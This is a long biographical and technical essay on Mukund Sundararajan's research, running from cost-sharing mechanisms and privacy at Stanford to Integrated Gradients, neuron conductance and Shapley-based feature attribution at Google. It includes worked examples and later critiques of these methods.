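# Mukund Sundararajan: from cost-sharing theory at Stanford to explaining neural networks at Google

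## Cost sharing at Stanford and a first attribution method at Google, 2004–2011

Mukund Sundararajan is a computer scientist who received his doctorate from Stanford in 2009 and joined Google the same year. He is best known for Integrated Gradients, a method for dividing a neural network's prediction among its inputs, which he introduced with Taly and Yan in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The mathematics behind it comes from an older problem in economics, how to divide a bill fairly, which was the subject of his doctorate.

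His first papers were on other subjects. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2004 paper on aligning draft genome sequences and a 2005 correctness proof for two security protocols, IEEE 802.11i for wireless networks and TLS for internet traffic. John Mitchell, a co-author of that proof, and Tim Roughgarden, who works on algorithms and game theory, jointly advised his doctorate, according to the notice for *Trade-offs in Cost-sharing*, a talk Sundararajan gave as a student.

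### Three aims that conflict

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules for situations in which people hold private information and may gain by misreporting it. In the textbook case, a seller wants a single good to go to the buyer who values it most, but only the buyers know their own values. Buyers will bid too low if the winner pays their own bid, and too high if the winner pays nothing. William Vickrey proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid then has no effect on the price, each buyer's best strategy is to bid their true value.

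The problem is harder when a good costs something to provide and several people can have it at once, as with a network connection. A cost-sharing mechanism is a rule that uses people's bids to decide who receives a service and what each pays towards its cost. *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) starts from three aims. Bidding one's true value should be the best strategy (incentive compatibility), the payments should recover the cost (budget balance), and the people served should be the group for whom total value exceeds cost by the most (efficiency). Green, Kohlberg and Laffont, and separately Roberts, had proved in the 1970s that no mechanism achieves all three, even in very simple problems.

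A small example shows the conflict. Suppose a service costs 1 however many people use it, and four people value it at just under 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Their values add up to about 2.08, so efficiency calls for serving all of them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalises Vickrey's auction, serves all four and makes honesty the best strategy. It charges each person only for the loss that their presence causes the others. But any three of these people value the service at more than 1 between them, so they would have bought it without the fourth. Nobody's presence causes the others a loss, so VCG collects nothing towards the cost of the service.

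If the payments must cover the cost, one way to set them is the Shapley value, which divides a total among contributors by giving each the average of what they add over all the orders in which they could join. In this example, whoever joins first adds the whole cost of 1 and everyone after adds zero. Each of n people comes first in one nth of the orders, so each pays 1/n.

The economist Hervé Moulin turned shares of this kind into a mechanism. It offers each person their share as a price, removes anyone who bid less, recalculates the shares for those who remain, and repeats until everyone left accepts. If a person's share can only rise as others leave, no one gains by lying about what they would pay. Dobzinski and Ovadia (2018) describe the Shapley version more compactly as serving the largest group in which every member is willing to pay their Shapley value.

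With the four people, the procedure ends with nobody getting the service. The first price is 1/4, slightly more than the fourth person will pay. The price for the remaining three is 1/3, and the third person refuses. The second then refuses 1/2, and the first, left with the full cost of 1, also refuses. Serving all four would have produced value of about 2.08 at a cost of 1, so the net loss is about 1.08.

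With n people whose values follow the same pattern, the wasted value is the harmonic number Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. It grows slowly but without limit, roughly as the natural logarithm of n, and reaches about 5.2 for a hundred people and 7.5 for a thousand.

### The 2009 thesis

In his doctoral thesis, *Trade-offs in Cost Sharing*, Sundararajan (2009) asked how close to efficient a truthful mechanism can be while recovering its cost. Most researchers had responded to the impossibility theorem by picking two of these three aims and ignoring the third.

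That needs a measure of closeness, and the obvious one fails. Feigenbaum and colleagues had shown that every truthful mechanism whose revenue roughly matches its cost will, for some values, produce no welfare at all where some was available. As a fraction of the best possible welfare, then, every mechanism scores zero in the worst case. Roughgarden and Sundararajan compared the loss with the cost of the service. Write W(S) for the total value to a group S minus the cost of serving it, C(S), and let B be the best group to serve. Their guarantee has the form

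W(B) − W(S) ≤ ρ · C(B),

where S is the group that the mechanism serves and a smaller ρ is better. In the example ρ is about 1.08. The guarantee is worth most when the service is clearly worth having: if the best group's surplus is η times its cost, the mechanism secures at least a fraction 1 − ρ/η of that surplus. With a surplus of five times the cost, the four-person figure guarantees 78% of it. When value barely exceeds cost it guarantees nothing useful. *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017), a later paper in the same field, defends the measure on just this ground, since it directs a designer towards the cases where a mechanism ought to make a noticeable difference.

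The thesis's first result gives the exact worst-case loss of Moulin mechanisms. It depends on the share that the mechanism would charge each member of a group at the moment of joining, if members joined one at a time. In the four-person example, those shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and their sum is 2.08 times the true cost. The largest such factor over all groups and all orders is the "summability" of the cost shares, written α. Roughgarden and Sundararajan proved that a Moulin mechanism guarantees ρ = α − 1 if and only if its shares have summability α. The proof tracks the value already shut out plus the joining shares of those who remain. This total falls each time the procedure removes someone from the best group, and summability limits how far it can exceed the actual cost plus the value shut out.

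This is useful in practice because it turns a question about every possible set of private values into one about the cost function alone. If cost grows as the square root of the number of people served and they split it equally, α is about 2 however large the group. The completely flat cost in the example makes α grow logarithmically. For all submodular costs, where each extra person adds less the more people are already served, the Shapley shares have a summability of at most Hₖ, where k is the size of the best group. Roughgarden and Sundararajan acknowledge that Moulin and Scott Shenker had already reached this bound by another route. The harder result concerned Steiner tree problems, in which clients want a connection to a server over a network and the cost is that of the cheapest set of links joining them. No one had an efficiency guarantee for these problems. Jain and Vazirani's existing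 cost shares turned out to lose an amount that grows as the square of log k, and no Moulin mechanism that keeps its revenue within a constant factor of the cost can improve on that rate.

A designer can reduce the loss, measured as cost plus excluded value, by charging less than the full cost. Dividing the Shapley charges by roughly √log n brings the loss down to the order of √log n, but no Moulin mechanism does better, however large a deficit it runs.

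The second part of the thesis avoids some of these limits by changing the order of the offers. Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008) call the new procedures acyclic mechanisms in *Beyond Moulin Mechanisms*. A Moulin mechanism makes its offers to everyone at once, whereas an acyclic mechanism makes them one by one and ends the round at the first refusal, so people further down the list never learn what they would have paid.

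Their paper includes a set of prices for two people, here called Xavier and Yasmin, that shows why the change matters. If both are served, Xavier pays 1/2 and Yasmin pays 1. If only one is served, that person pays 1/2. Suppose Xavier values the service at 0.4 and Yasmin values it at 0.75. With simultaneous offers, both refuse, and if the mechanism removes Yasmin first, she loses a service she would have bought for 1/2. She would do better to pretend she values it at 1, wait for Xavier to drop out, and pay 1/2. If Xavier gets his offer first, he refuses and the round ends before Yasmin gets one. She accepts an offer of 1/2 in the next round, so she has no reason to lie.

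Acyclic mechanisms improve greatly on Moulin mechanisms for some problems, such as vertex cover, where the task is to pick nodes of a network so that every link touches at least one of them. With k participants, every Moulin mechanism for vertex cover has a worst-case ratio that grows at least as fast as the cube root of k, for both cost recovery and efficiency. Mehta and colleagues obtained an acyclic mechanism that is within a factor of 2 on cost recovery and a factor of order log k on efficiency. Many standard approximation algorithms also yield suitable prices for acyclic mechanisms without further design work. However, acyclic mechanisms protect less against collusion. They guarantee only that at least one member of a group that coordinates its lies fails to gain, while in a Moulin mechanism such a group cannot help one member without harming another.

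Both of these results concern particular families of mechanism. The thesis's third result is a lower bound on the loss of every truthful mechanism that balances its budget, including mechanisms that use randomness and meet their requirements only on average. The bound applies even to the flat-cost service of the four-person example, so the logarithmic loss of Moulin's procedure there is within a constant factor of the best possible. Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues (2018) show in *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?*, a journal version of work from 2008, that the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss for this problem among deterministic mechanisms that treat equal bidders equally. Sundararajan also identified a simple mechanism that is optimal, up to a constant factor, for any cost that never falls as the group grows, though he acknowledged that no fast algorithm implements it.

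### Privacy, auctions and the move to Google

Sundararajan's second line of research at Stanford, on privacy, grew partly out of an internship at Yahoo! Research. In *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* (2008, presented at a conference in 2009), Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan studied how to publish a count, such as the number of people in a database with incomes above $100,000, without exposing anyone in it. They adopted the standard of differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record barely alter the probability of any published answer. Adding random noise achieves this, but different readers care about different kinds of error and know different things beforehand. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a single kind of noise, whose probability shrinks by a constant factor with each step away from the true count, works as well for every such reader as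 noise designed for that reader alone, provided the reader reinterprets the published number sensibly. For example, with a database of five people and a factor of one half, a reader who knows that the true count is either 0 or 5 would be wrong two times in three by taking the published number at face value, and one time in twelve by rounding it to the nearer of 0 and 5. In *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (2010), Sundararajan and Mangesh Gupte extended the result to readers who plan for the worst case.

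Sundararajan moved to Google between late February and December 2009. The paper with Roughgarden, dated 26 February, gives a Stanford address, while *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009), from that December, lists Sundararajan at Google. The December paper, co-written with Mitchell, defends reacting to attacks after they happen, a practice that security experts tend to look down on. A defender who gradually shifts budget towards the routes that attackers have used does almost as well over time as the best fixed plan drawn up with full knowledge of the system. The result assumes that no single attack is ruinous and that money can move freely between defences.

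Much of his other work was on auctions. At Stanford, Sundararajan had already written about sponsored search, the auctions that place advertisements beside search results, and in 2011 he published work with Krishnamurthy Iyer and Ramesh Johari on repeated auctions in which bidders learn over time. The paper that matters most for his later career is *Robust Mechanisms for Risk-Averse Sellers* (2010), because his co-author Qiqi Yan, then another of Roughgarden's students, later co-authored Integrated Gradients with him.

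Auction theorists usually try to maximise average revenue. Sundararajan and Yan considered sellers who also dislike uncertainty. If one buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a price of 1/2 brings the highest average revenue, 1/4, but half the time it brings nothing. A seller whose utility is the square root of revenue should ask 1/3, and one whose utility is the cube root should ask 1/4. An auction house acting for many sellers may know none of these preferences, so Sundararajan and Yan looked for one price that does tolerably well for all of them. When there are enough items for every buyer, their "Hedge" mechanism sets a price somewhat below the revenue-maximising one and guarantees any risk-averse seller at least half of the best achievable expected utility, the largest fraction any mechanism can guarantee. The guarantee requires that buyers' values come from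 a "regular" distribution, a standard condition on the distribution's shape, and it falls to one eighth when items are scarce. Bhalgat and colleagues later allowed the buyers to be risk-averse too but, as *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (2012) points out, assumed that the designer knows everyone's attitude to risk.

### From sharing costs to explaining changes

Sundararajan's first work on attribution also dealt with advertising. Attribution means dividing a model's output, or a change in a number, among the things that produced it. For example, an advertiser who pays per click might see clicks rise from 100 to 150 over a week while the average price per click rises from $1 to $2. Spending then goes from $100 to $300, and the problem is to decide how much of the extra $200 is due to the clicks and how much to the price.

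Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, treat this as a cost-sharing problem in which the change replaces the bill and the variables replace the people. Budget balance becomes "completeness", the requirement that the attributions add up to the whole change. One of the three earlier aims, getting people to report their private values truthfully, no longer applies, because variables such as click counts have no private values. The remaining question is what counts as a fair division.

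Two simple methods give wrong results. The first multiplies each variable's change by its rate of effect at the final values. The 50 extra clicks at $2 come to $100 and the extra dollar on 150 clicks comes to $150, for a total of $250, but the bill rose by only $200. The second method divides the whole final bill between the variables, does the same for the initial bill, and subtracts each variable's initial share from its final share. Suppose the price had stayed at $1 while clicks rose from 100 to 150. If each bill were split equally between price and clicks, this method would attribute $25 of the $50 increase to the price, although the price never changed.

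Sun and Sundararajan therefore started from axioms, properties they required of a method before choosing it. Besides completeness, they required five. A variable that has no effect on the result gets zero attribution (Dummy). If the result is a sum of two parts, each variable's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the parts (Additivity). Relabelling the variables does not change their attributions (Anonymity). If raising a variable can never lower the result, an increase in it never gets a negative attribution (Conditional Nonnegativity). Changing a variable's units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the attributions (Affine Scale Invariance).

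Two established methods from the cost-sharing literature satisfy all of these. The Aumann–Shapley method is the version of the Shapley value for continuous quantities. It moves every variable from its initial to its final value at the same steady pace, along a straight line between the two points, and adds up the small changes that each variable causes on the way. For a function f with initial values r and final values s, the attribution to variable i is

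(sᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + t(s − r)) dt,

that is, the change in the variable times its average rate of effect along the line. For the advertiser, the average price along the line is $1.50, so 50 extra clicks account for $75. The average number of clicks is 125, so the extra dollar per click accounts for $125. The total is $200.

The Shapley–Shubik method changes one variable at a time and averages the results over all possible orders. Clicks account for $50 if they change first, at the old price, and $100 if they change second, at the new price. The average is again $75, which leaves $125 for the price.

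The two procedures agree because spending is a multilinear function, meaning that no term in it contains a variable squared or raised to a higher power. Sun and Sundararajan proved that exactly one method satisfies the axioms for multilinear functions, even when any separate function of each single variable is added, and that both procedures compute it.

Sun and Sundararajan warn that the method can mislead if the analyst chooses the wrong inputs. In their example, an advertiser buys 100 clicks from search pages at $1 each and 100 from other websites at 1 cent each. Later both prices double, and the number of cheaper clicks grows to 10,000. The overall average price falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents. Attribution based on that average would show price changes reducing spending, even though every price the advertiser faced had doubled. Sun and Sundararajan recommend calculating attributions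 for each type of click separately and then adding them up. They also restrict the method to functions that the analyst knows exactly and to changes that have already happened.

Uniqueness fails outside this class of functions. For f = x²y, with both variables going from 0 to 1, the straight-line method gives x two thirds of the change and y one third, while averaging over orders gives each half. Both methods satisfy every axiom, so the axioms alone are not enough to choose between them. Sun and Sundararajan proved that, for every function outside the class, the two methods differ at some point. Neural networks generally fall outside the class, so using the straight-line method on them needs a further justification.

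## Integrated Gradients, 2016–2017

At Google, Sundararajan helped build Analyza, a system for people who want answers from data but cannot write database queries. He and Yan were two of its five authors. As Dhamdhere, McCurley and colleagues describe in *Analyza* (2017), a user types something like "france revenue and clicks", and the system turns it into a database query or a spreadsheet formula. It also restates the question in English so that the user can spot a misreading. One version served a large sales force, and more than 2,000 people asked it over 70,000 questions in just over a year. Another became a feature of a spreadsheet product. Analyza relied on hand-written rules because the team had too little data at first to train a machine-learning system and doubted that one would be precise enough.

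Ankur Taly, who had by then worked with Sundararajan and Yan on Integrated Gradients, co-authored the follow-up, *Abductive Matching in Question Answering* (2017), with Dhamdhere, McCurley and colleagues. They kept the rules and used a small neural network only to guess what the rules had missed. Given the question "in what movie was barton also the producer?", the rules can find the right row of a table from the word "producer", but they cannot match "movie" to the column headed "Title". The network learned such pairings from examples. It raised accuracy on a standard set of questions about Wikipedia tables from 35.22% to 40.42%, against a previous best of 38.7%. Because the network did only this job, the system could show users which part of its reasoning was a guess.

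### Why the plain gradient fails

Most deep neural networks have no such readable parts. A network that recognises objects in photographs takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a score for each label, such as "reflex camera". The gradient of a score lists, for each input, how fast the score changes when that input alone changes slightly. In a linear model these numbers are the coefficients, which practitioners routinely inspect to see which inputs matter, so the gradient is a natural first thing to try on a network.

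The gradient stops working as a measure of an input's importance when the score levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2 and the baseline, the reference input for the explanation, is 0, the output has risen by 1. Only x can have caused that rise, yet the gradient at 2 is zero.

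Large networks level off in the same way. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), the first version of their work, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan scaled the brightness of each of thirty photographs from zero to its normal level. They tracked the score for the top label in Inception, a 22-layer object-recognition network. The score flattened for every photograph, for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of or above the camera. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so they can hardly have been the reason for the prediction.

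### The method

Their solution was to use the gradients of the darkened images too. Integrated Gradients is the Aumann–Shapley method applied to a network F, with the baseline x′ as the starting point and the input x as the end point. Each input's attribution is its average gradient along the line times the distance it moves:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The 2016 paper cites Sundararajan's earlier work with Sun as a precedent. For the single-input network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

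In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With five steps in the same example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and zero at the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. Twenty-five steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the true value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the result because the attributions should add up to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. If they do not, more steps are needed. Each step takes one gradient, which standard software can compute without changes to the network.

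### From tests to axioms

In 2016, Sundararajan and his two co-authors judged the method partly by experiment. One test measured how much of the attribution fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the object in a photograph. Integrated Gradients placed a larger share inside the box than plain gradients did for 82 of 100 images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. But a network may legitimately use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly, and an accurate method would then do badly on this test. Another test deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the network's score fell. Deletion produces images unlike those used in training, which could lower the score even if the deleted pixels were unimportant.

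By 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues had concluded that no test they could think of would separate a faulty method from a faulty model. They therefore argued from axioms, as Sundararajan had done in 2011. Completeness, the adding-up requirement, carried over from that work. Two more axioms were aimed at existing methods:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the network scores them differently, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
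- Implementation Invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently their designers built them.

Plain gradients break Sensitivity, as the single-input network shows. So do deconvolutional networks and Guided Backpropagation, which send a signal backwards through the network and block it at some units. Two other methods, DeepLift and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, avoid the problem by measuring changes from a baseline, but they break Implementation Invariance. They replace the gradient at each unit with a ratio of two changes, and such ratios do not combine across layers in the way that gradients do. The paper's example is a pair of networks that compute the same function:

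ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

With inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, both networks output 1. Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in each network. DeepLift gives the same attributions for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second.

### Applications to images, text and molecules

The two papers applied the method to several kinds of network. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the attributions highlighted lesions. They were positive around the edge of a lesion and negative inside it, which suggests that the network relied on the boundary.

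With text, the method divides a prediction among the input words. In the 2016 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues, a language model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 as the next word after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated Gradients attributed 0.66 to "more" and smaller positive and negative amounts to the other words, while the plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what type of answer a question needs, hoping to find new phrases for hand-written rules. They used the same collection of Wikipedia-table questions as in the question-answering work. The attributions confirmed that "how many" signals a number and showed that "total number" does too. They also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, an accident of the training data. In a translation system, most of the attribution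 for the German "morgen" went to "morning".

The chemistry network predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, several carbon atoms received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. Although this network predicted well, it had only one layer for combining information between atoms, so it could not tell these carbons apart.

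Each input gets a single number, so the method cannot express that two inputs matter only in combination. Both papers acknowledge this.

### Is the straight line the only choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line to averaging over orders partly for practical reasons. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so evaluating one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Switching inputs one at a time also creates mixtures of image and baseline that may look nothing like the training data. They were less sure which method divides the change more fairly. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. The straight-line method attributes the whole change to the first input, while averaging over orders attributes half to each. They called the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

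Sundararajan and colleagues also offered a mathematical argument in two steps, and later authors found a gap in each. The first step concerns path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. They stated that only path methods satisfy Completeness, Implementation Invariance, Dummy and Linearity. Linearity is a stronger form of Additivity that also covers weighted sums. They took this result from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out that Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that shares are never negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, whose scores can go down as well as up.

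Without those assumptions, routes that double back satisfy the axioms too. Suppose the output is x₁x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1. One route goes once around the edge of the square (right, up, left, down) and then right and up to the far corner. It gives x₁ an attribution of −1 and x₂ an attribution of 2. The total is 1, as Completeness requires, but x₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output.

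The second step was a theorem that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. A path preserves symmetry if two variables get equal attributions whenever swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the baseline and the input. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, observed that this condition constrains the path only when the values are equal, so the path need not be straight elsewhere. They also corrected the conditions for Completeness, since a continuous function can have zero slope almost everywhere and still rise from 0 to 1. Their stricter version limits how steep the function can be and requires a gradient at almost every point of the path. They still saw no reason to abandon the straight line in practice.

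Lundstrom and colleagues closed the first gap by adding an axiom called "non-decreasing positivity", which says that no attribution may be negative if moving the inputs from the baseline towards their final values never lowers the output. This leaves only methods that average over paths that never turn back. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the second gap in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) by adding Affine Scale Invariance. Under this axiom, attributions cannot depend on the inputs' units or zero points, so the path must keep the same shape for every baseline and input. Symmetry makes the path straight when the values are equal, so it must always be straight. Sun and Sundararajan had included Affine Scale Invariance and a close relative of non-decreasing positivity among their axioms in 2011, so these additions largely restore requirements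 that the 2017 paper had dropped.

This result still compares only methods that use a single path, which excludes averaging over orders. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other three characterisations drop that restriction but need more specific axioms. One repairs a separate uniqueness argument in Sundararajan and Najmi's *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), which had the same problem with negative attributions. Another requires a method to divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents when the baseline is zero, which rules out the equal split that averaging over orders gives for x²y. Anyone who thinks the equal split is fairer can reject this axiom, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

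### The choice of baseline

None of these proofs determines which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues justify having one by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. They recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros for each word. A near-zero score is not enough by itself, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If that picture were the baseline, its features would affect the explanation.

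A black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, because the pixel is the same in the baseline and the image. Lundstrom and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a blackbird, whose black pixels get zero even if the model used their darkness to identify the bird. Suppose a score falls by 1 as a pixel goes from black to white. A black pixel then gets zero against a black baseline and +1 against a white one. Both values are correct, because each measures the change in score from its own baseline.

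Other researchers have proposed averaging over several baselines. A TensorFlow tutorial uses one black and one white image, while Erion and colleagues (2021) use images from the training set because, they argue, plain black and white images are unlike anything the network has learned from. The attributions then add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of the baselines. In the example, averaging black and white gives the pixel +1/2. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the baselines.

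### Networks with random weights

A different kind of criticism came from inside Google. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change its explanations completely. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the explanations before and after. For several methods, including Integrated Gradients, the explanations still looked similar, and the pixels kept much the same order of importance.

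Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in Adebayo and colleagues' analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had discarded the signs of the attributions, so pixels that count for a label were treated the same as pixels that count against it. They had also included pixels whose attribution is zero regardless of the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are black, and a black baseline gives all of them zero attribution. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items. If two lists have zeros in the same half of their positions and random positive numbers elsewhere, their rank correlation is above 0.8.

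Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation dropped to zero as they randomised the network. When they discarded the signs but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at around 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to the formula, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between image and baseline, so the result still contains part of the image even when the gradient is random. Multiplying images by random numbers produced almost the same correlation, 0.424. They did not claim to have shown that such explanations are trustworthy, and agreed that visualisations needed more work.

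Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues responded in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with a larger study that reported correlations both with and without signs. It confirmed that the signed correlation for Integrated Gradients falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. But the outline of a bird remained visible in the pictures after they randomised several blocks of the network. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not use to classify new images. Their Integrated Gradients pictures still showed the shape of the digit, and an analyst could have taken them for genuine explanations. In these tests, plain gradients passed, Guided Backpropagation failed, and Integrated Gradients fell in between.

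The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. The signed numbers depend on what the network has learned, but a picture made from them can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing useful, because the picture contains the image itself. That matters most for people who see only the picture. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that for some methods the measurements showed a change that was hard to see. The randomisation test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier and checks both the correlations and the pictures.

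## Attribution to neurons, feature combinations and training data, 2018–2023

Integrated Gradients divides a prediction among a network's inputs. Sundararajan and several co-authors later divided predictions among internal units, combinations of features, and training examples.

### Hidden units

The hidden units of a deep network compute thousands of intermediate values. Researchers often judged a unit's importance by its value, called its activation, or by its activation times the gradient. In *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan showed how both measures can mislead. The activation of a ReLU is never negative, even when the unit lowers the score, and the gradient is zero wherever the output has levelled off.

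They proposed conductance, the part of an Integrated Gradients attribution that passes through a given hidden unit. The conductance of a unit y is

Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα,

where the integral runs along the same straight line from baseline to input. For each input, the formula multiplies how fast the output changes with the unit by how fast the unit changes with the input. It averages the product along the line, multiplies by the distance the input moves, and adds up the results for all the inputs. The conductances in any one layer add up to the whole change in the score.

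For example, suppose a unit doubles its input and the output is the unit's value capped at 1. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output reaches 1 halfway and stays there. The gradient is zero when the input is 1, so gradient times activation gives the unit zero. The product inside the integral is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the conductance is 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception's filters, groups of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. They first switched off filters one at a time and compared the drop in the score with each filter's estimated importance. Across 100 photographs, the correlation with the drop was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for activation alone. They attributed the higher correlation for gradient times activation to the test, since switching off a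 single filter is much like computing a gradient. That is plausible, but it means the test cannot show that conductance is better than gradient times activation.

The second test was more favourable. They took five labels at a time, such as five breeds of dog or five kinds of boat, and used about 30 images per label to pick the most important filters. They then trained a simple linear classifier on only those filters and tested it on about 20 other images per label. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across four sets of labels, five filters chosen by conductance gave 68.9% accuracy, against 56.9% for gradient times activation and 46.5% for activation. With 20 filters, conductance's lead over gradient times activation shrank to 87.8% against 84.4%.

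The calculation was so slow that the first test stopped at 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) introduced a faster method. The terms in the formula that do not involve F, summed over all the inputs, equal the unit's change along the line. A program can therefore record the unit's value at each step and multiply each change by the gradient, without following every input separately. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this faster method on models that rank search results.

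### Combinations of features

A single number per feature cannot show that "not" and "good" matter as a pair. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extended the Shapley value to give combinations credit of their own. They treat each feature as present or absent and write F(S) for the score when only the features in S are present. The analyst chooses the largest size of combination to report. If that size is two, a single feature i gets F({i}) − F(∅), the change it makes on its own. A pair gets the average of

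F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)

over all orders in which the features could join, where T is the set of features that come before both i and j. The expression measures how much more the two add together than they add separately.

When the inputs of F = xy change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), neither variable alone raises the output above zero, so each gets no credit individually. The pair gets all the credit, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

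Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that no other index satisfies their five axioms. Four, including Completeness, are versions of the usual Shapley value axioms. The new one, Interaction Distribution, covers functions that are zero unless every member of some group is present, and requires that smaller combinations from that group get no credit unless they are of the largest size reported.

The older Shapley interaction index does not satisfy Completeness, as a majority vote among three people shows. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair of voters one third, since any two can decide the vote, while the older index gives each pair zero and the trio −2. However, the Shapley–Taylor index adds larger interactions to those of the largest size reported, so a three-way effect appears as three pairwise ones when only pairs are reported. The computation also doubles with each added feature. For text,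 Dhamdhere and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients to find the few most influential words. In a film review that began "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and "disappointed" was 78% of the total change in the sentiment score.

*Faith-Shap* (2022), which proposes a rival index, compares the competing axioms. The older index and the Shapley–Taylor index are each the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms, so a proof of uniqueness is a reason to choose an index only for someone who already accepts its axioms.

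### Many Shapley values

Researchers had often justified methods for explaining the effects of single features by citing the theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies certain axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi objected that the theorem is about games in which every group of players has a known worth. A model needs a value for every feature, so an analyst has to decide what it would output if some were missing, and the attribution is unique only after that decision.

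One option, which they call Baseline Shapley, fills in missing features with baseline values. Another averages the model's output over the cases in the data that have the same values for the known features. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used this conditional approach to define SHAP, a popular explanation method.

The conditional approach can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the output is y². Nearly all cases have x = 1, with y equally likely to be 1 or 2, and one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. The average output is about 2.5, while the output for the rare case is 25. Learning either that x is 5 or that y is 5 identifies the rare case, so each variable gets half of the 22.5 difference, whereas Baseline Shapley gives x zero. With the conditional approach, an auditor might wrongly conclude that a lending model had used a forbidden characteristic.

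Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing with records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but the conditional approach also gave credit to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise, so that no two patients shared a value, all ten features got identical attributions. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the problem, but the results then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

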